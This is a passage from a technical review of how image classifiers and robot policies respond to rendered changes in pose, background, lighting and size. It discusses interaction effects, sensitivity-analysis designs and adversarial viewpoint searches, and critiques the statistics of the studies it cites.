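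An animal skin removes the teapot's usual surface and adds evidence for a different class. The textures in PUG: ImageNet are mostly plain colours or patterns such as sky and grass, and they reduced accuracy much less. One of its nine textures is the object's own, so a model that recognised every object with its own texture and lost 90 percent of its accuracy on the other eight would have averaged 20 percent. All eleven models scored higher than that, and ResNet-50 scored 27.0 percent. The models and objects differ between the two studies, but the comparison suggests that much of the drop in the 3DB test came from the misleading skin rather than the missing surface.

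Leclerc and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on coffee to recognize mugs, so they rendered a mug containing different mixtures of water, milk and coffee from viewpoints where its inside is visible. The classifier gave the same label for every mixture at only 20.7 percent of these viewpoints.

This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A viewpoint counts as unstable if just one of many mixtures changes the label, and the classifier recognised the mug poorly even in an easy pose, so small changes could tip it from one label to another. The way the labels varied with the liquid is better evidence. The classifier was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water moved its answers towards "bucket", and adding milk moved them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". If the labels had changed only because the classifier was unsure, the new label would not have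 depended on the liquid. Still, not every change of label was a failure, since "cup" is a reasonable label for a mug of milk.

### Light and position

Colouring the light or moving the object to another part of the picture barely affected the models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. They suggest that augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering training photographs, may explain this. Shifting a photograph imitates a new position, and changing its colours imitates coloured light, but no simple edit can turn an object over or enlarge it while leaving the background as it was.

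The hypothesis fits their ranking of the factors, but a simpler explanation is that photographs already show objects in many positions and under many kinds of light, so the models may have learned to cope with both without any augmentation. In PUG: ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 26.9 percent when the camera rolled and 38.1 percent when it circled the object, even though rolling the camera only rotates the picture, which is an easy edit to imitate. An edit therefore matters only if training included it. A direct test would be to train one network twice, with and without colour changes, and test both under coloured light.

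Robustness to position and light colour was also easy to lose. When Ibrahim and colleagues varied one factor for 5 percent of the training objects and kept the rest canonical, the gaps for position and light colour rose from about 5 and 2 points to nearly 40. The gaps returned to their starting level only when many more objects varied. They describe the rise as overfitting. With so few varied objects, the model could memorise how those objects look in unusual positions or light, which would not help it with new objects.

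In PUG: ImageNet, by contrast, light was the hardest factor, with an average accuracy of 8.5 percent. The dataset varies only the light's colour, although the main text of *PUG* describes the factor as light intensity. Both studies therefore varied colour, so the different effects of colour and brightness cannot explain why their results differ.

Part of the difference comes from the type of score. Ibrahim and colleagues report small losses relative to the canonical setting, while the 8.5 percent is a raw accuracy that also reflects the difficulty of the opera house scene. ResNet-50 scored 13.6 percent in that scene and 29.5 percent on average across the 64 environments. The 3DB test showed a fivefold difference between the pier and the factory yard, so the opera house alone might account for a drop of that size.

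The lack of training on renders is a less likely reason. Both studies tested a CLIP model that had learned from two billion captioned images, without training it on renders. In the tests of Ibrahim and colleagues, the model scored 31.9 percent both in the canonical setting and under coloured light. In PUG: ImageNet, the model scored 26.0 percent across the environments and 3.3 percent on the light images.

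An eightfold drop seems large for one building to cause, so the colours may well have contributed. PUG's coloured lights are as saturated as a screen allows. If the only light is pure red, a blue object turns black and the image's green and blue channels are empty. A spotlight on one object in front of an ordinary photograph probably leaves much more of the picture intact. Comparing the white-lit and coloured images would show how much of the drop comes from colour.

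Even a clean result for the colour of light would not cover its other properties. Galella and colleagues vary the light's direction and power but not its colour. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for models that control robots, separately tests the light's colour, its direction, the strength of highlights on shiny surfaces and whether objects cast shadows. *SynDORBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, uses morning, noon, evening and midnight scenes. These settings change several properties together, so a failure on evening scenes could be due to long shadows or dim light.

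### ImageNet accuracy as a guide to robustness

The Meta and Mila researchers found little sign in PUG: ImageNet that a model's score on ordinary photographs predicts how well it classifies changed scenes. ViT-Base scored slightly higher than Swin on ImageNet photographs (84.3 versus 83.6 percent) but lower on every factor. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored almost nine points lower than ResNet-50 on the photographs but higher on every factor except light.

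For each factor, *PUG* reports the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on its renders. None of the ten correlations was statistically significant, and *PUG* concludes that no significant relationship exists. That is accurate, but the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The reported p-values match a sample of only nine models, and with nine, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The highest was 0.61, for camera roll, and eight of the ten were positive. The sample also mixes models trained on ImageNet's labels with CLIP models that were not, which tends to weaken any correlation that holds within each group.

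Galella and colleagues avoid that mixture, since all 20 of their models had trained on the same ImageNet photographs. They report that camera distance and elevation caused the most failures regardless of a model's ImageNet accuracy. They also compared how strongly each model reacted to each of the nine factors. By this measure, recent convolutional networks were similar to transformers, while older networks formed a separate group. They take this as evidence that the finer details of a network's design matter more than whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. But recent networks usually also come with newer training methods, including heavier augmentation, so the similarity may be due as much to training as to design.

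### Finding the cause of a failure

A model's scores on two sets of test images can also differ by chance, for instance if one set happens to contain harder viewpoints. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), which tests the frozen features of vision models, avoids this by rendering the same views again after replacing spheres with cylinders, moving the light or changing the floor. The cameras, object positions, labels and random noise stay the same, so each image has an exact counterpart. *BYO-Eval* (2025) instead changes a factor gradually to find the level at which a vision-language model begins to fail. For example, it increases the blur in pictures of poker games in five steps.

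Neither method can tell a missing view from a shortcut. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes a procedure that does. For each factor, it groups the test images by the factor's value and compares the model's error between and within the groups:

F = variation in error between groups / variation in error within groups

A large F means the model's error depends on the factor. The procedure then checks whether the model does worse on values that were rare or absent in training. If so, it classes the factor as a gap in coverage. If not, but F is significant for a factor that should be irrelevant to the task, it classes the factor as a shortcut.

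Sarkar tested this procedure on a model with known faults. He trained a classifier to tell three simple shapes apart in 30,000 images in which the horizontal position always gave away the shape and only a few of 40 orientations occurred. The procedure classified both faults correctly, with an F of 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position. But it also found a significant F of 5.8 for size, in which Sarkar had planted no fault. Because this F was higher than the one for position, someone who did not know the faults would have looked into size first. The order of the checks also matters, because a factor that is both a shortcut and poorly covered is always classified as a gap in coverage.

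In a second experiment, Sarkar trained a network to outline objects in simple generated scenes, then used extra training images and a penalty to correct its reliance on the background. The F for background complexity fell from 89.8 to 9.8, but the F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. He interprets this as sensitivity moving from one factor to another. The rise may be less worrying than that, because the network's overlap with the true outlines had improved from 0.948 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. With almost no errors, scores vary so little within each group that even a tiny difference between camera angles produces a huge F.

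## Combined factors and how much of the scene space a test covers

A one-factor-at-a-time test can show how a classifier handles a mug on its side in a familiar kitchen and an upright mug on a beach, but not how it handles a mug on its side on a beach. Photographs often depart from the canonical setting in several ways at once, so it matters whether the separate results predict the combined one.

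### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a classifier has the following accuracy on rendered mugs (the numbers are made up):

| Pose | Kitchen | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 90% | 80% |
| On its side | 75% | 30% |

The beach alone costs 10 points and the turn alone costs 15. If these losses simply added up, accuracy with both changes would be 90 − 10 − 15 = 65 percent. The classifier scores only 30 percent, and the difference is the interaction:

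interaction = 30 − 65 = −35 points

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the settings of the other factors. Moving the mug to the beach lowers the score by 10 points when the mug is upright and by 45 points when it lies on its side, so the main effect of the beach is −27.5 points. A test that starts with the mug upright and changes one factor at a time finds only the 10-point loss.

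One possible cause is that the classifier can recognise a mug from either its upright outline or the kitchen around it, so it fails only when both are missing. But an interaction in accuracy can also appear when nothing inside the model combines the two factors. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, and its margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. Suppose the margin is 3 for the upright mug in the kitchen, and the beach background and the turn each lower it by 2. Either change alone leaves a margin of 1 and a correct label, but the two together lower the margin to −1 and cause an error, even though their effects on the margin simply add.

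The size of an interaction depends on the scale. Adding the two drops in accuracy predicts 65 percent for the beach and the turn together. On a ratio scale, accuracy falls to 80/90 of its original value with the beach and 75/90 with the turn, which predicts 66.7 percent for the combination. On the scale of odds (right answers per wrong answer), the values are 9 with neither change, 4 with the beach and 3 with the turn, which predicts odds of 4 × 3 / 9 = 1.33, or 57 percent. The observed 30 percent is far below all three predictions. If the classifier had scored 60 percent, the result would have been 5 points below the additive prediction but 3 points above the odds prediction, so even the sign of the interaction would depend on the scale.

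Adding losses in percentage points works badly when the losses are large. For the fine-tuned models of Ibrahim and colleagues, the losses from pose, background and size add up to 92.3 points, more than the 82.7 percent the models scored in the canonical setting. The sum therefore predicts an accuracy below zero when all three change, so any real result, however poor, would count as a positive interaction. Multiplying the ratios gives a more sensible prediction of about 18 percent.

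### How much of the space single-factor tests reach

Researchers in many fields use sensitivity analysis, which tests a mathematical model by changing its inputs and observing the output. A renderer followed by a classifier is such a model, with scene factors as inputs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) introduced a geometric argument against changing the inputs one at a time, which Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) restate in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*.

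Scale every factor to run from 0 to 1, with the canonical value in the middle. With two factors the possible scenes fill a square, with three a cube, and with k factors a k-dimensional cube. A one-factor-at-a-time test starts at the centre and moves towards the middle of each face. All its points lie within a ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces, and this ball's share of the cube's volume is

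share = π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Number of factors | Ball's share of the cube |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

The ball's share of the cube shrinks as factors are added because most of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies near its corners, where many factors are far from their canonical values at once. With ten factors, a corner is more than three times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. Even the ball overestimates the test's coverage, since the tested points form only a cross inside it.

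A test can miss an effect that appears only in the region it leaves out. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (Andrea Saltelli, UABDivulga, 2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. It describes an analyst who moves one input at a time as totally blind to what the model does elsewhere. That is too strong if the effects of the factors add up on some known scale, because the single-factor results then predict every corner of the cube, however little of it they cover. The volume argument also gives every scene equal weight, although few photographs show a mug that is tiny, upside down and lit in red. The geometry does establish that single-factor results alone cannot reveal whether the effects add up.

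Backgrounds have no middle value, so for a real image set it is easier to count combinations. PUG: ImageNet has 88,328 images of 724 assets, or 122 per asset. *PUG* lists 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 18 camera orientations, 18 object orientations and 7 light settings. A test of every combination would need

64 × 7 × 9 × 18 × 18 × 7 = 9,144,576 images per asset

The existing images cover about one combination in 75,000. At one second per image, the full set for all 724 assets would take 64 GPUs more than three years.

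Covering every pair of values takes far fewer images. Each of the 64 backgrounds must appear with each of the 18 camera orientations, so each asset needs at least 64 × 18 = 1,152 images. The same images can also cover other pairs, although a real design may need somewhat more than the minimum. The minimum for all assets is about 834,000 images, which takes less than four hours on 64 GPUs.

PUG: Animals could use a full grid because it has fewer factors and fewer values per factor, which makes 3,072 images per animal. With a full grid, researchers can calculate every interaction among the factors and hold some combinations out of training.

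### Designs that change several factors

In random sampling, the researcher draws a value for every factor in every image. The average result estimates accuracy over the whole space, and its precision depends on the number of images rather than the number of factors. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The researcher can also estimate main effects from the same images, for example by comparing all the small objects with all the large ones, because the other factors average out. A failure that occurs in one scene in 10,000 will probably not show up in 1,000 images.

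Latin hypercube sampling spreads the images more evenly. For n images, it divides each factor's range into n equal slices, uses each slice once, and shuffles the slices separately for each factor. Galella and colleagues used it to choose the 5,000 images of each object in MAPS, so each of their nine factors took 5,000 different values. A grid of at most 5,000 images would have allowed only two values per factor, since three values each make 19,683 combinations.

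They then fitted a formula to each model's margin, with a term for each factor, its square, and each product of two factors:

margin ≈ b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢxᵢ² + Σ dᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The coefficients d measure the pairwise interactions. The squared terms were useful for camera elevation, because the margin fell disproportionately at very low and very high angles. A test with only two elevations could not have detected that curve. The coefficients also revealed differences between models with similar accuracy. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet scored about the same on ImageNet and on the random MAPS scenes, but differed markedly in sensitivity to background saturation and light power.

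This formula describes smooth interactions between two factors, so it would blur a sudden failure in a small region of the scene space. An interaction in the margin is also not the same as an interaction in accuracy, as the mug with a margin of 3 showed.

A covering array is a set of images in which every pair of values from different factors occurs together at least once. The two poses and two backgrounds from the first table, combined with white or red light, give eight combinations, but four well-chosen ones cover every pair. The accuracies below come from the first table and assume that the colour of the light makes no difference.

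| Pose | Background | Light | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Kitchen | White | 90% |
| Upright | Beach | Red | 80% |
| On its side | Kitchen | Red | 75% |
| On its side | Beach | White | 30% |

The array reveals the bad combination but not its cause, which could be the pose with the beach, the pose with white light, or the beach with white light. The averages are misleading. Accuracy is 60 percent in white light and 77.5 percent in red, so red light appears to help by 17.5 points even though the light has no effect. The apparent benefit is exactly half of the interaction between pose and background. Statisticians say the design confounds the effect of light with that interaction.

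The same four scenes are a small fractional factorial design, which tests a chosen fraction of all combinations. Larger fractions confound main effects only with effects that are likely to be small. Six factors with two values each have 64 combinations, and a suitable half of them is enough to estimate all six main effects and all 15 pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among four or more factors are negligible. However, two values per factor cannot show whether the response to that factor is curved.

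The Morris method stays closest to the one-factor-at-a-time test. It changes one factor at a time, but from many random starting scenes. For a starting scene x, the elementary effect of factor i is

eᵢ(x) = [y(x with factor i moved by Δ) − y(x)] / Δ

where y is the output, such as the margin. The average of these effects measures the factor's overall influence, and their spread shows whether the influence depends on the starting scene. In the mug example, the effects of the beach are −10 and −45 points. A wide spread can come from a curved effect as well as from an interaction, and it doesn't identify the other factor involved. Twenty starting scenes and six factors need only 140 images, but those images may be badly placed: according to *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026), a Morris design can leave much of the space uncovered and repeat some points.

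Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the factors, much as Aubry and Russell divided the variance of a network's features. The first-order index of factor i is

Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

To calculate a factor's first-order index, the researcher averages the output for each value of the factor and divides the variance of these averages by the total variance. In the mug table, pose accounts for 50 percent of the variance, background for 36 percent and their interaction for 14 percent. A factor's total index also includes every interaction it takes part in, so it is 64 percent for pose and 50 percent for background.

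These indices need more images than the Morris method. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes a star arrangement, with one random scene and one further scene for each factor. With six factors, 1,000 stars of seven scenes each would take 7,000 images per object. A low index still does not rule out a serious failure, because a failure in a handful of scenes adds little to the variance if other factors already cause many errors.

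### Measured interactions

Leclerc and colleagues give the clearest example from an image classifier. They charted ResNet-18's accuracy on an orange for each combination of zoom and background, averaged over random poses. At double zoom, the model usually recognised the orange, but not in one mountain panorama. A test of zoom in almost any other panorama would have missed this failure.

However, this is one object in one panorama, and Leclerc and colleagues picked it from a chart with many cells, where some extreme values are likely. The panorama's late-afternoon light may have contributed to the failure, as well as its scenery. The result is good evidence that such failures exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

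For each of their 2,700 objects, Ibrahim and colleagues rendered 1,166 images that vary every pair of the five factors, using 11 values each for pose, position, size and light colour, and 10 backgrounds. Using the 101 values and 25 backgrounds of the single-factor images would have required about 71,000 images per object, so they used fewer values and backgrounds. They also rendered 1,000 images per object that vary all five factors, drawn at random from a grid of 146,410 combinations. The paired images can show whether the losses from pose and background add up, which the single-factor gaps cannot, and the all-factor images can be used to estimate accuracy over the whole grid.

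Robotics has more direct measurements. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, studied robot policies, the programs that turn camera images into movements. Their simulated benchmark, Factor World, can change such things as the table's texture, the light, the camera's position and the distractors, which are irrelevant objects on the table. They tested all 21 pairs of seven factors and compared each pair with the harder of its two factors:

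difference = (success with both changed − success with the harder one changed) / success with the harder one changed

For 16 of the 21 pairs, the difference was between −6 and 6 percent. Two of the others, object texture with distractors and light with distractors, were easier than the harder factor alone. Xie and colleagues concluded that most pairs do not compound and that researchers can study the factors separately.

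If a second change does not lower accuracy further once the first is present, the two factors interact, so their finding does not mean that the effects add up. In the mug example, this pattern would give 75 percent for the mug on its side on the beach, while adding the losses gives 65 percent. The two rules predict nearly the same accuracy when one factor has a small effect by itself, so tests of many pairs of factors cannot distinguish between them.

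The tests on a real robot illustrate the difficulty. The robot's task was to pick up a named object.

| Change | Success rate | Prediction from adding the losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | |
| New table texture | 52.8% | |
| New background | 88.9% | |
| New distractors | 80.6% | |
| Texture and background | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Texture and distractors | 50.0% | 41.7% |

The two pairs scored 6 and 8 points higher than the sum of the losses predicts. But a rate of 52.8 percent is 19 successes in 36 attempts, which has a standard error of about 8 points, so the results fit either rule. The data do make a collapse like the one in the mug example unlikely, at least for these two pairs.

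Averages can also hide interactions that go in opposite directions. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, ran six robot policies on 400 simulated task set-ups. They changed the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting position, the image quality, the accuracy of its movements and the wording of the instruction, first separately and then all together with the same values. Every set-up appears in every condition, so they could track each one. Suppose two changes, tested separately, each leave a 75 percent success rate. If both cause failures in the same set-ups, 75 percent of the set-ups succeed in both tests. If they cause failures in different set-ups, only 50 percent do. Multiplying the rates gives 56 percent, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

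An emergent failure, in the study's terms, is a set-up in which the robot succeeds under each of the six changes alone but fails under all six together. A compensated success is a set-up in which the robot fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six together. In one case, emergent failures and compensated successes nearly cancelled out in the average, although the outcome had changed in 29.0 percent of the set-ups. The highest share of changed outcomes in any condition was 34.5 percent.

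Chance could account for part of this, though only for policies that act partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara ran these policies a second time and found similar rates of both outcomes, but chance alone would also produce similar rates each time. In each set-up, a policy has six chances to fail under the single changes and only one under the combined change. If a policy succeeded in 95 percent of runs regardless of the conditions, it would still fail at least one of the six single tests in about 26 percent of set-ups, and most of these would count as compensated successes. A more direct check would be to run each set-up twice under identical conditions and count how often the outcome changes.

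### When to change one factor at a time

Changing one factor at a time is still the right way to explain a particular failure. If a classifier misses an elephant in a dim museum, a researcher can restore the light, then the background, then the pose, and see which change brings back the right label. A random sample of scenes would not explain that particular error. Saltelli and colleagues say modellers keep using the one-at-a-time method partly because its results are easy to interpret and partly because modellers are reluctant to move far from a baseline they trust.

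Varying a single factor also suits a model that will work close to its canonical setting, such as one that inspects parts under a fixed camera and lamp, where only one condition is likely to drift at a time. It is a sensible first test when rendering is slow. Changing many factors together can also produce broken scenes that somebody has to find and remove. For example, an enlarged and turned object may poke through a wall.

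Changing one factor at a time is a poor basis for ranking factors in general or for calling a model robust. Coloured light barely affected the models Ibrahim and colleagues tested, but the objects were otherwise canonical. The light may matter more when the object is also turned and small. A program that searches for failures will usually need fewer images to find the worst scene than an even sample would.

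Repeating the single-factor test from several different starting scenes would improve it and take relatively few images. Ten starting scenes for PUG: ImageNet would take about 1,220 images per asset, close to the minimum of 1,152 for covering every pair. They would not cover every pair, but they would show whether changing the pose still lowers accuracy more than changing the background when the object is small or the light is red.

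## Searching for the poses and lighting that make a model fail

A search looks for any scene in which a model fails, whereas a sweep, such as a grid of poses and backgrounds, estimates how often it fails. A search usually uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next scene to render, and a custom policy in 3DB can do this.

Sweeps and searches measure different kinds of robustness. Let c(v) be 1 if a classifier labels an object correctly in pose v, and 0 if it doesn't:

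average-case accuracy = mean of c(v) over all poses

worst-case accuracy = minimum of c(v) over all poses

If the classifier misses a mug in one pose out of 10,000, its average-case accuracy on the mug is 99.99 percent and its worst-case accuracy is zero. For a set of objects, worst-case accuracy is the share that the classifier recognises in every pose. A search gives only an upper limit on this share, because it may overlook poses in which the classifier fails.

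Pose searches resemble adversarial attacks, which cause errors by changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see. But a pose search changes the scene itself, often by a lot. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places such searches on the boundary between adversarial robustness and the ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

### Search methods

The simplest method is to draw poses at random until the model fails on one. If the model fails on a share p of all poses, the chance that n draws include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When it fails on half the poses, five draws find a failure 97 percent of the time. When it fails on one pose in 10,000, a 95 percent chance of finding a failure requires about 30,000 draws.

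Gradients can reduce the number of draws. Let L be the classifier's loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability, and let w be the numbers that describe the pose. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂x × ∂x/∂w

where x is the image. The first factor shows how each pixel affects the loss, and any standard neural network library can compute it. The second shows how each pixel changes as the object moves, which is a problem for rasterisation, because a tiny movement either leaves a pixel unchanged or switches it abruptly to another triangle's colour. The derivative is therefore zero or undefined. A differentiable renderer replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual blend, which gives a usable slope but a less accurate picture.

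Finite differences estimate the gradient of the loss without differentiating the renderer. The researcher renders the scene with one pose parameter slightly raised, then slightly lowered, and divides the difference in loss by the difference between the two parameter values. This works with any renderer but needs two images per parameter at every step of the search.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, compared these methods on a harder task, finding a pose that makes a classifier give one particular wrong label. For the typical object, random search succeeded for 78 percent of the target labels, finite differences for 92 percent and the differentiable renderer for 32 percent. The differentiable renderer's gradients were noisy, and its score is not strictly comparable because its lighting and level of detail differed slightly. Each method had 100 steps, but a finite-difference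 step used 18 renders, two for each of the nine numbers describing the pose, while a random step apparently used one. With an equal number of renders, random search might have done about as well as finite differences.

Evolution strategies also need only the model's outputs. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, start from a correctly labelled image and draw slightly different camera settings from a bell-shaped distribution around it. They render an image for each and run the classifier on it. The search ends if the classifier mislabels any of the images. Otherwise, it keeps the settings that gave the correct label the lowest probability, moves the centre of the distribution towards them, stretches the distribution in the direction that lowered that probability, and draws again, for up to 15 rounds. Madan and colleagues found that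 gradients from a differentiable renderer worked poorly with so few camera settings to adjust.

All these methods need a 3D model of the object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network trained on photographs of one object from known camera positions. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the NeRF returns a colour and a density. To render a pixel, a program follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it, weighted by density and by how much of the light gets through. This process is differentiable, but computing gradients for a 400 by 400 pixel image would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of GPU memory, so *ViewFool* also uses an evolution strategy.

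Their search looks for a distribution p(v) of bad viewpoints:

maximise over p: E[L(v)] + λ × H(p)

E[L(v)] is the average loss over viewpoints drawn from p, and H(p) is the entropy of p, which is larger when p is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the distribution would shrink to a single worst viewpoint. A photographer could not match that viewpoint exactly, and it might fool the classifier only because of a flaw in the NeRF. Training the NeRF and finding the viewpoints took about 11 GPU hours per object.

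### Strange poses of familiar objects

Alcorn and colleagues searched for failures of Inception-v3, a convolutional network that labels 77 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that the network recognised well, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a park bench. In 36 ordinary views of each object, upright and at moderate distances, the network was right 83 percent of the time. They then rendered the objects at random rotations, positions and distances, against a plain background and under bright, medium and dark light. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09 percent of these images correctly.

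That figure depends on the chosen range of poses. Alcorn and colleagues sampled all rotations equally often and let the distance vary widely, and the correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera. Many of the failures must therefore show objects that are small, and others show objects partly outside the frame. The 83 percent baseline is probably too high, because the network's own answers helped decide which models to keep. The gap between the two figures is still far too large for these choices to explain.

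The wrong labels varied widely. Across the 30 objects, the network gave 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Alcorn and colleagues also report that lighting made little difference, with a median gap of 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst light. But overall accuracy was only about 3 percent, so bad lighting could hardly have lowered it further, and the test cannot show that lighting has little effect on objects in ordinary poses.

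In a test of whether failures transfer to other networks, AlexNet mislabelled 99.9 percent and ResNet-50 99.4 percent of 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence. This is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it appears. AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67 percent of random poses, so its error rate could hardly have been higher on the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled.

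The test with YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, is more informative. For 13 objects that it recognised reliably in ordinary views, YOLOv3 recognised the object in 81 percent of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, but in 24.5 percent of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. Many of the same poses therefore cause errors in both networks.

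Retraining on the failures helped mainly with the objects used in retraining. Alcorn and colleagues added the failing poses of the 30 objects to the ImageNet photographs and retrained AlexNet. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 percent. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 percent. With a single 3D model per class, the network could learn what one particular bus looks like from below without learning much about buses in general. Ibrahim and colleagues saw similar overfitting when only a few of their training objects varied.

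### Small changes inside the training distribution

Strange poses are rare in training photographs, so the failures that Alcorn and colleagues found could reflect missing views. Madan and colleagues avoided this gap by controlling the training data. They rendered about half a million images of objects from 11 categories, drawing camera and light settings evenly from fixed ranges. All objects had the same plain material and background, so networks could not use either to identify the category. They trained seven networks on these images and searched for errors within the same ranges, starting from new images that each network had labelled correctly.

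| Network | Accuracy on new images | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The last two columns give the share of starting images for which the search found an error. The changes were small, averaging 1.83 percent of the camera's range and 6.52 percent of the light's range for ResNet-18. Two of the networks are designed to keep their answers stable when an object shifts sideways in the picture, but the search still found camera errors for about half of their images.

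Madan and colleagues conclude that errors lie close to most correctly labelled images, even without any domain shift. But their networks were not very accurate. A ResNet-18 that mislabels one new image in four will have many errors near its correct answers, especially since the errors showed no clear pattern across camera positions. In the table, the search for camera errors succeeded more often against the less accurate networks, which supports this explanation. The same result with a network that labels nearly all new images correctly would be stronger evidence.

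Madan and colleagues tested training on found failures only on an artificial task without images. Networks that separated two groups of random points with over 99 percent accuracy still had an error near almost every point until the training set became very large. For points in 100 dimensions, adding 20,000 of these errors to 100,000 training points didn't help at all. Madan and colleagues take this to mean that training on found failures is not enough.

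### Bad viewpoints and adversarial training

Dong and colleagues ran ViewFool on NeRFs of 100 synthetic objects. ResNet-50 mislabelled 19 percent of the naturally sampled views, 54 percent of views from random viewpoints and 89 percent of views from the distribution that the search found. At the centre of that distribution, it mislabelled 98 of the 100 objects. It still mislabelled 91 when they rendered the original 3D models from the same viewpoints, so flaws in the NeRFs explain few of the failures.

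They also photographed eight real objects with a phone, trained a NeRF on each, searched for a viewpoint that made a model fail, and filmed the real object from near that viewpoint. ResNet-50 mislabelled between 81 and 100 percent of the video frames for seven of the objects, including a pineapple, a shoe and a keyboard. It labelled the eighth, an orange, correctly in every frame. An orange looks much the same from all sides, like the balls in the 3DB test.

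Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, improved the search by letting it follow several clusters of viewpoints that cause errors at once. Their comparison of random and searched viewpoints shows how far average-case and worst-case results can differ. The table gives the share of images that each classifier mislabelled. The searched viewpoints come from the single-cluster version of the search.

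| Classifier | Random viewpoints | Searched viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.2% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 92.1% |
| DeiT-B | 32.3% | 80.6% |
| Swin-B | 19.9% | 74.0% |

At random viewpoints, Swin-B made less than a third as many errors as ResNet-50, but its advantage was much smaller in the worst case. Tests on random views therefore support choosing Swin-B over ResNet-50, but they can miss viewpoints where Swin-B fails badly.

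Ruan and colleagues then trained classifiers on the failures using adversarial training, which alternates between searching for viewpoints that raise the classifier's loss and adjusting the classifier to lower its loss there. They trained on nine objects from each of 100 classes and kept one per class for testing. The next table gives accuracy on the test objects at searched viewpoints.

| Extra training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
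|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Ordinary viewpoints | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Random viewpoints | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Searched viewpoints | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Ruan and colleagues' retraining hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Unlike the gains from Alcorn and colleagues' retraining, its gains carried over to new objects, perhaps because the classifiers saw nine objects per class instead of one. Ruan and colleagues also searched a narrower range of poses, which makes the task easier.

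The gains on photographs were much smaller. On ObjectNet, which includes many photographs taken from unusual viewpoints, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9 to 37.4 percent. On frames from real videos of five kinds of object, it rose by 0.5 to 5.5 points. Perhaps few of those photographs show the viewpoints the search found, which would leave little to gain. Part of the 50-point gain on renders may also come from learning how NeRF images look. Comparing the model's accuracy before and after training on a test set of photographs taken from the searched viewpoints would separate these explanations.

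Dong and colleagues published their bad viewpoints as ImageNet-V, a benchmark of 10,000 images. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70 to 80 percent on natural views, but none reached 50 percent on ImageNet-V. The best models on it were transformers. However, the search chose viewpoints that fool ResNet-50, which puts similar convolutional networks at a disadvantage. A fixed benchmark like this measures how well other models perform on one model's worst cases, and each model may have worse ones of its own.

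### Searches against vision-language models

Since 2024, researchers have also run such searches against vision-language models. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single photograph. The program cuts out the object, fills in the background, reconstructs the object in 3D, turns it, and pastes it back with an image generator that adds shadows. An evolution strategy then looks for a rotation, position and size that make the image match its correct description poorly.

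Early versions of this search tended to exploit the image generator by producing distorted objects and impossible scenes. The researchers trained a separate network to score how natural an image looks and added its score to the search objective. They report that OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, two earlier vision-language models, lost 65 to 80 percent of their recognition performance on the resulting images, and that GPT-4o's performance at describing images and answering questions about them fell by almost half. The naturalness score reduces the risk that distortions caused these errors but can't rule it out, because the generator redraws part of every image. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer assistants may do better.

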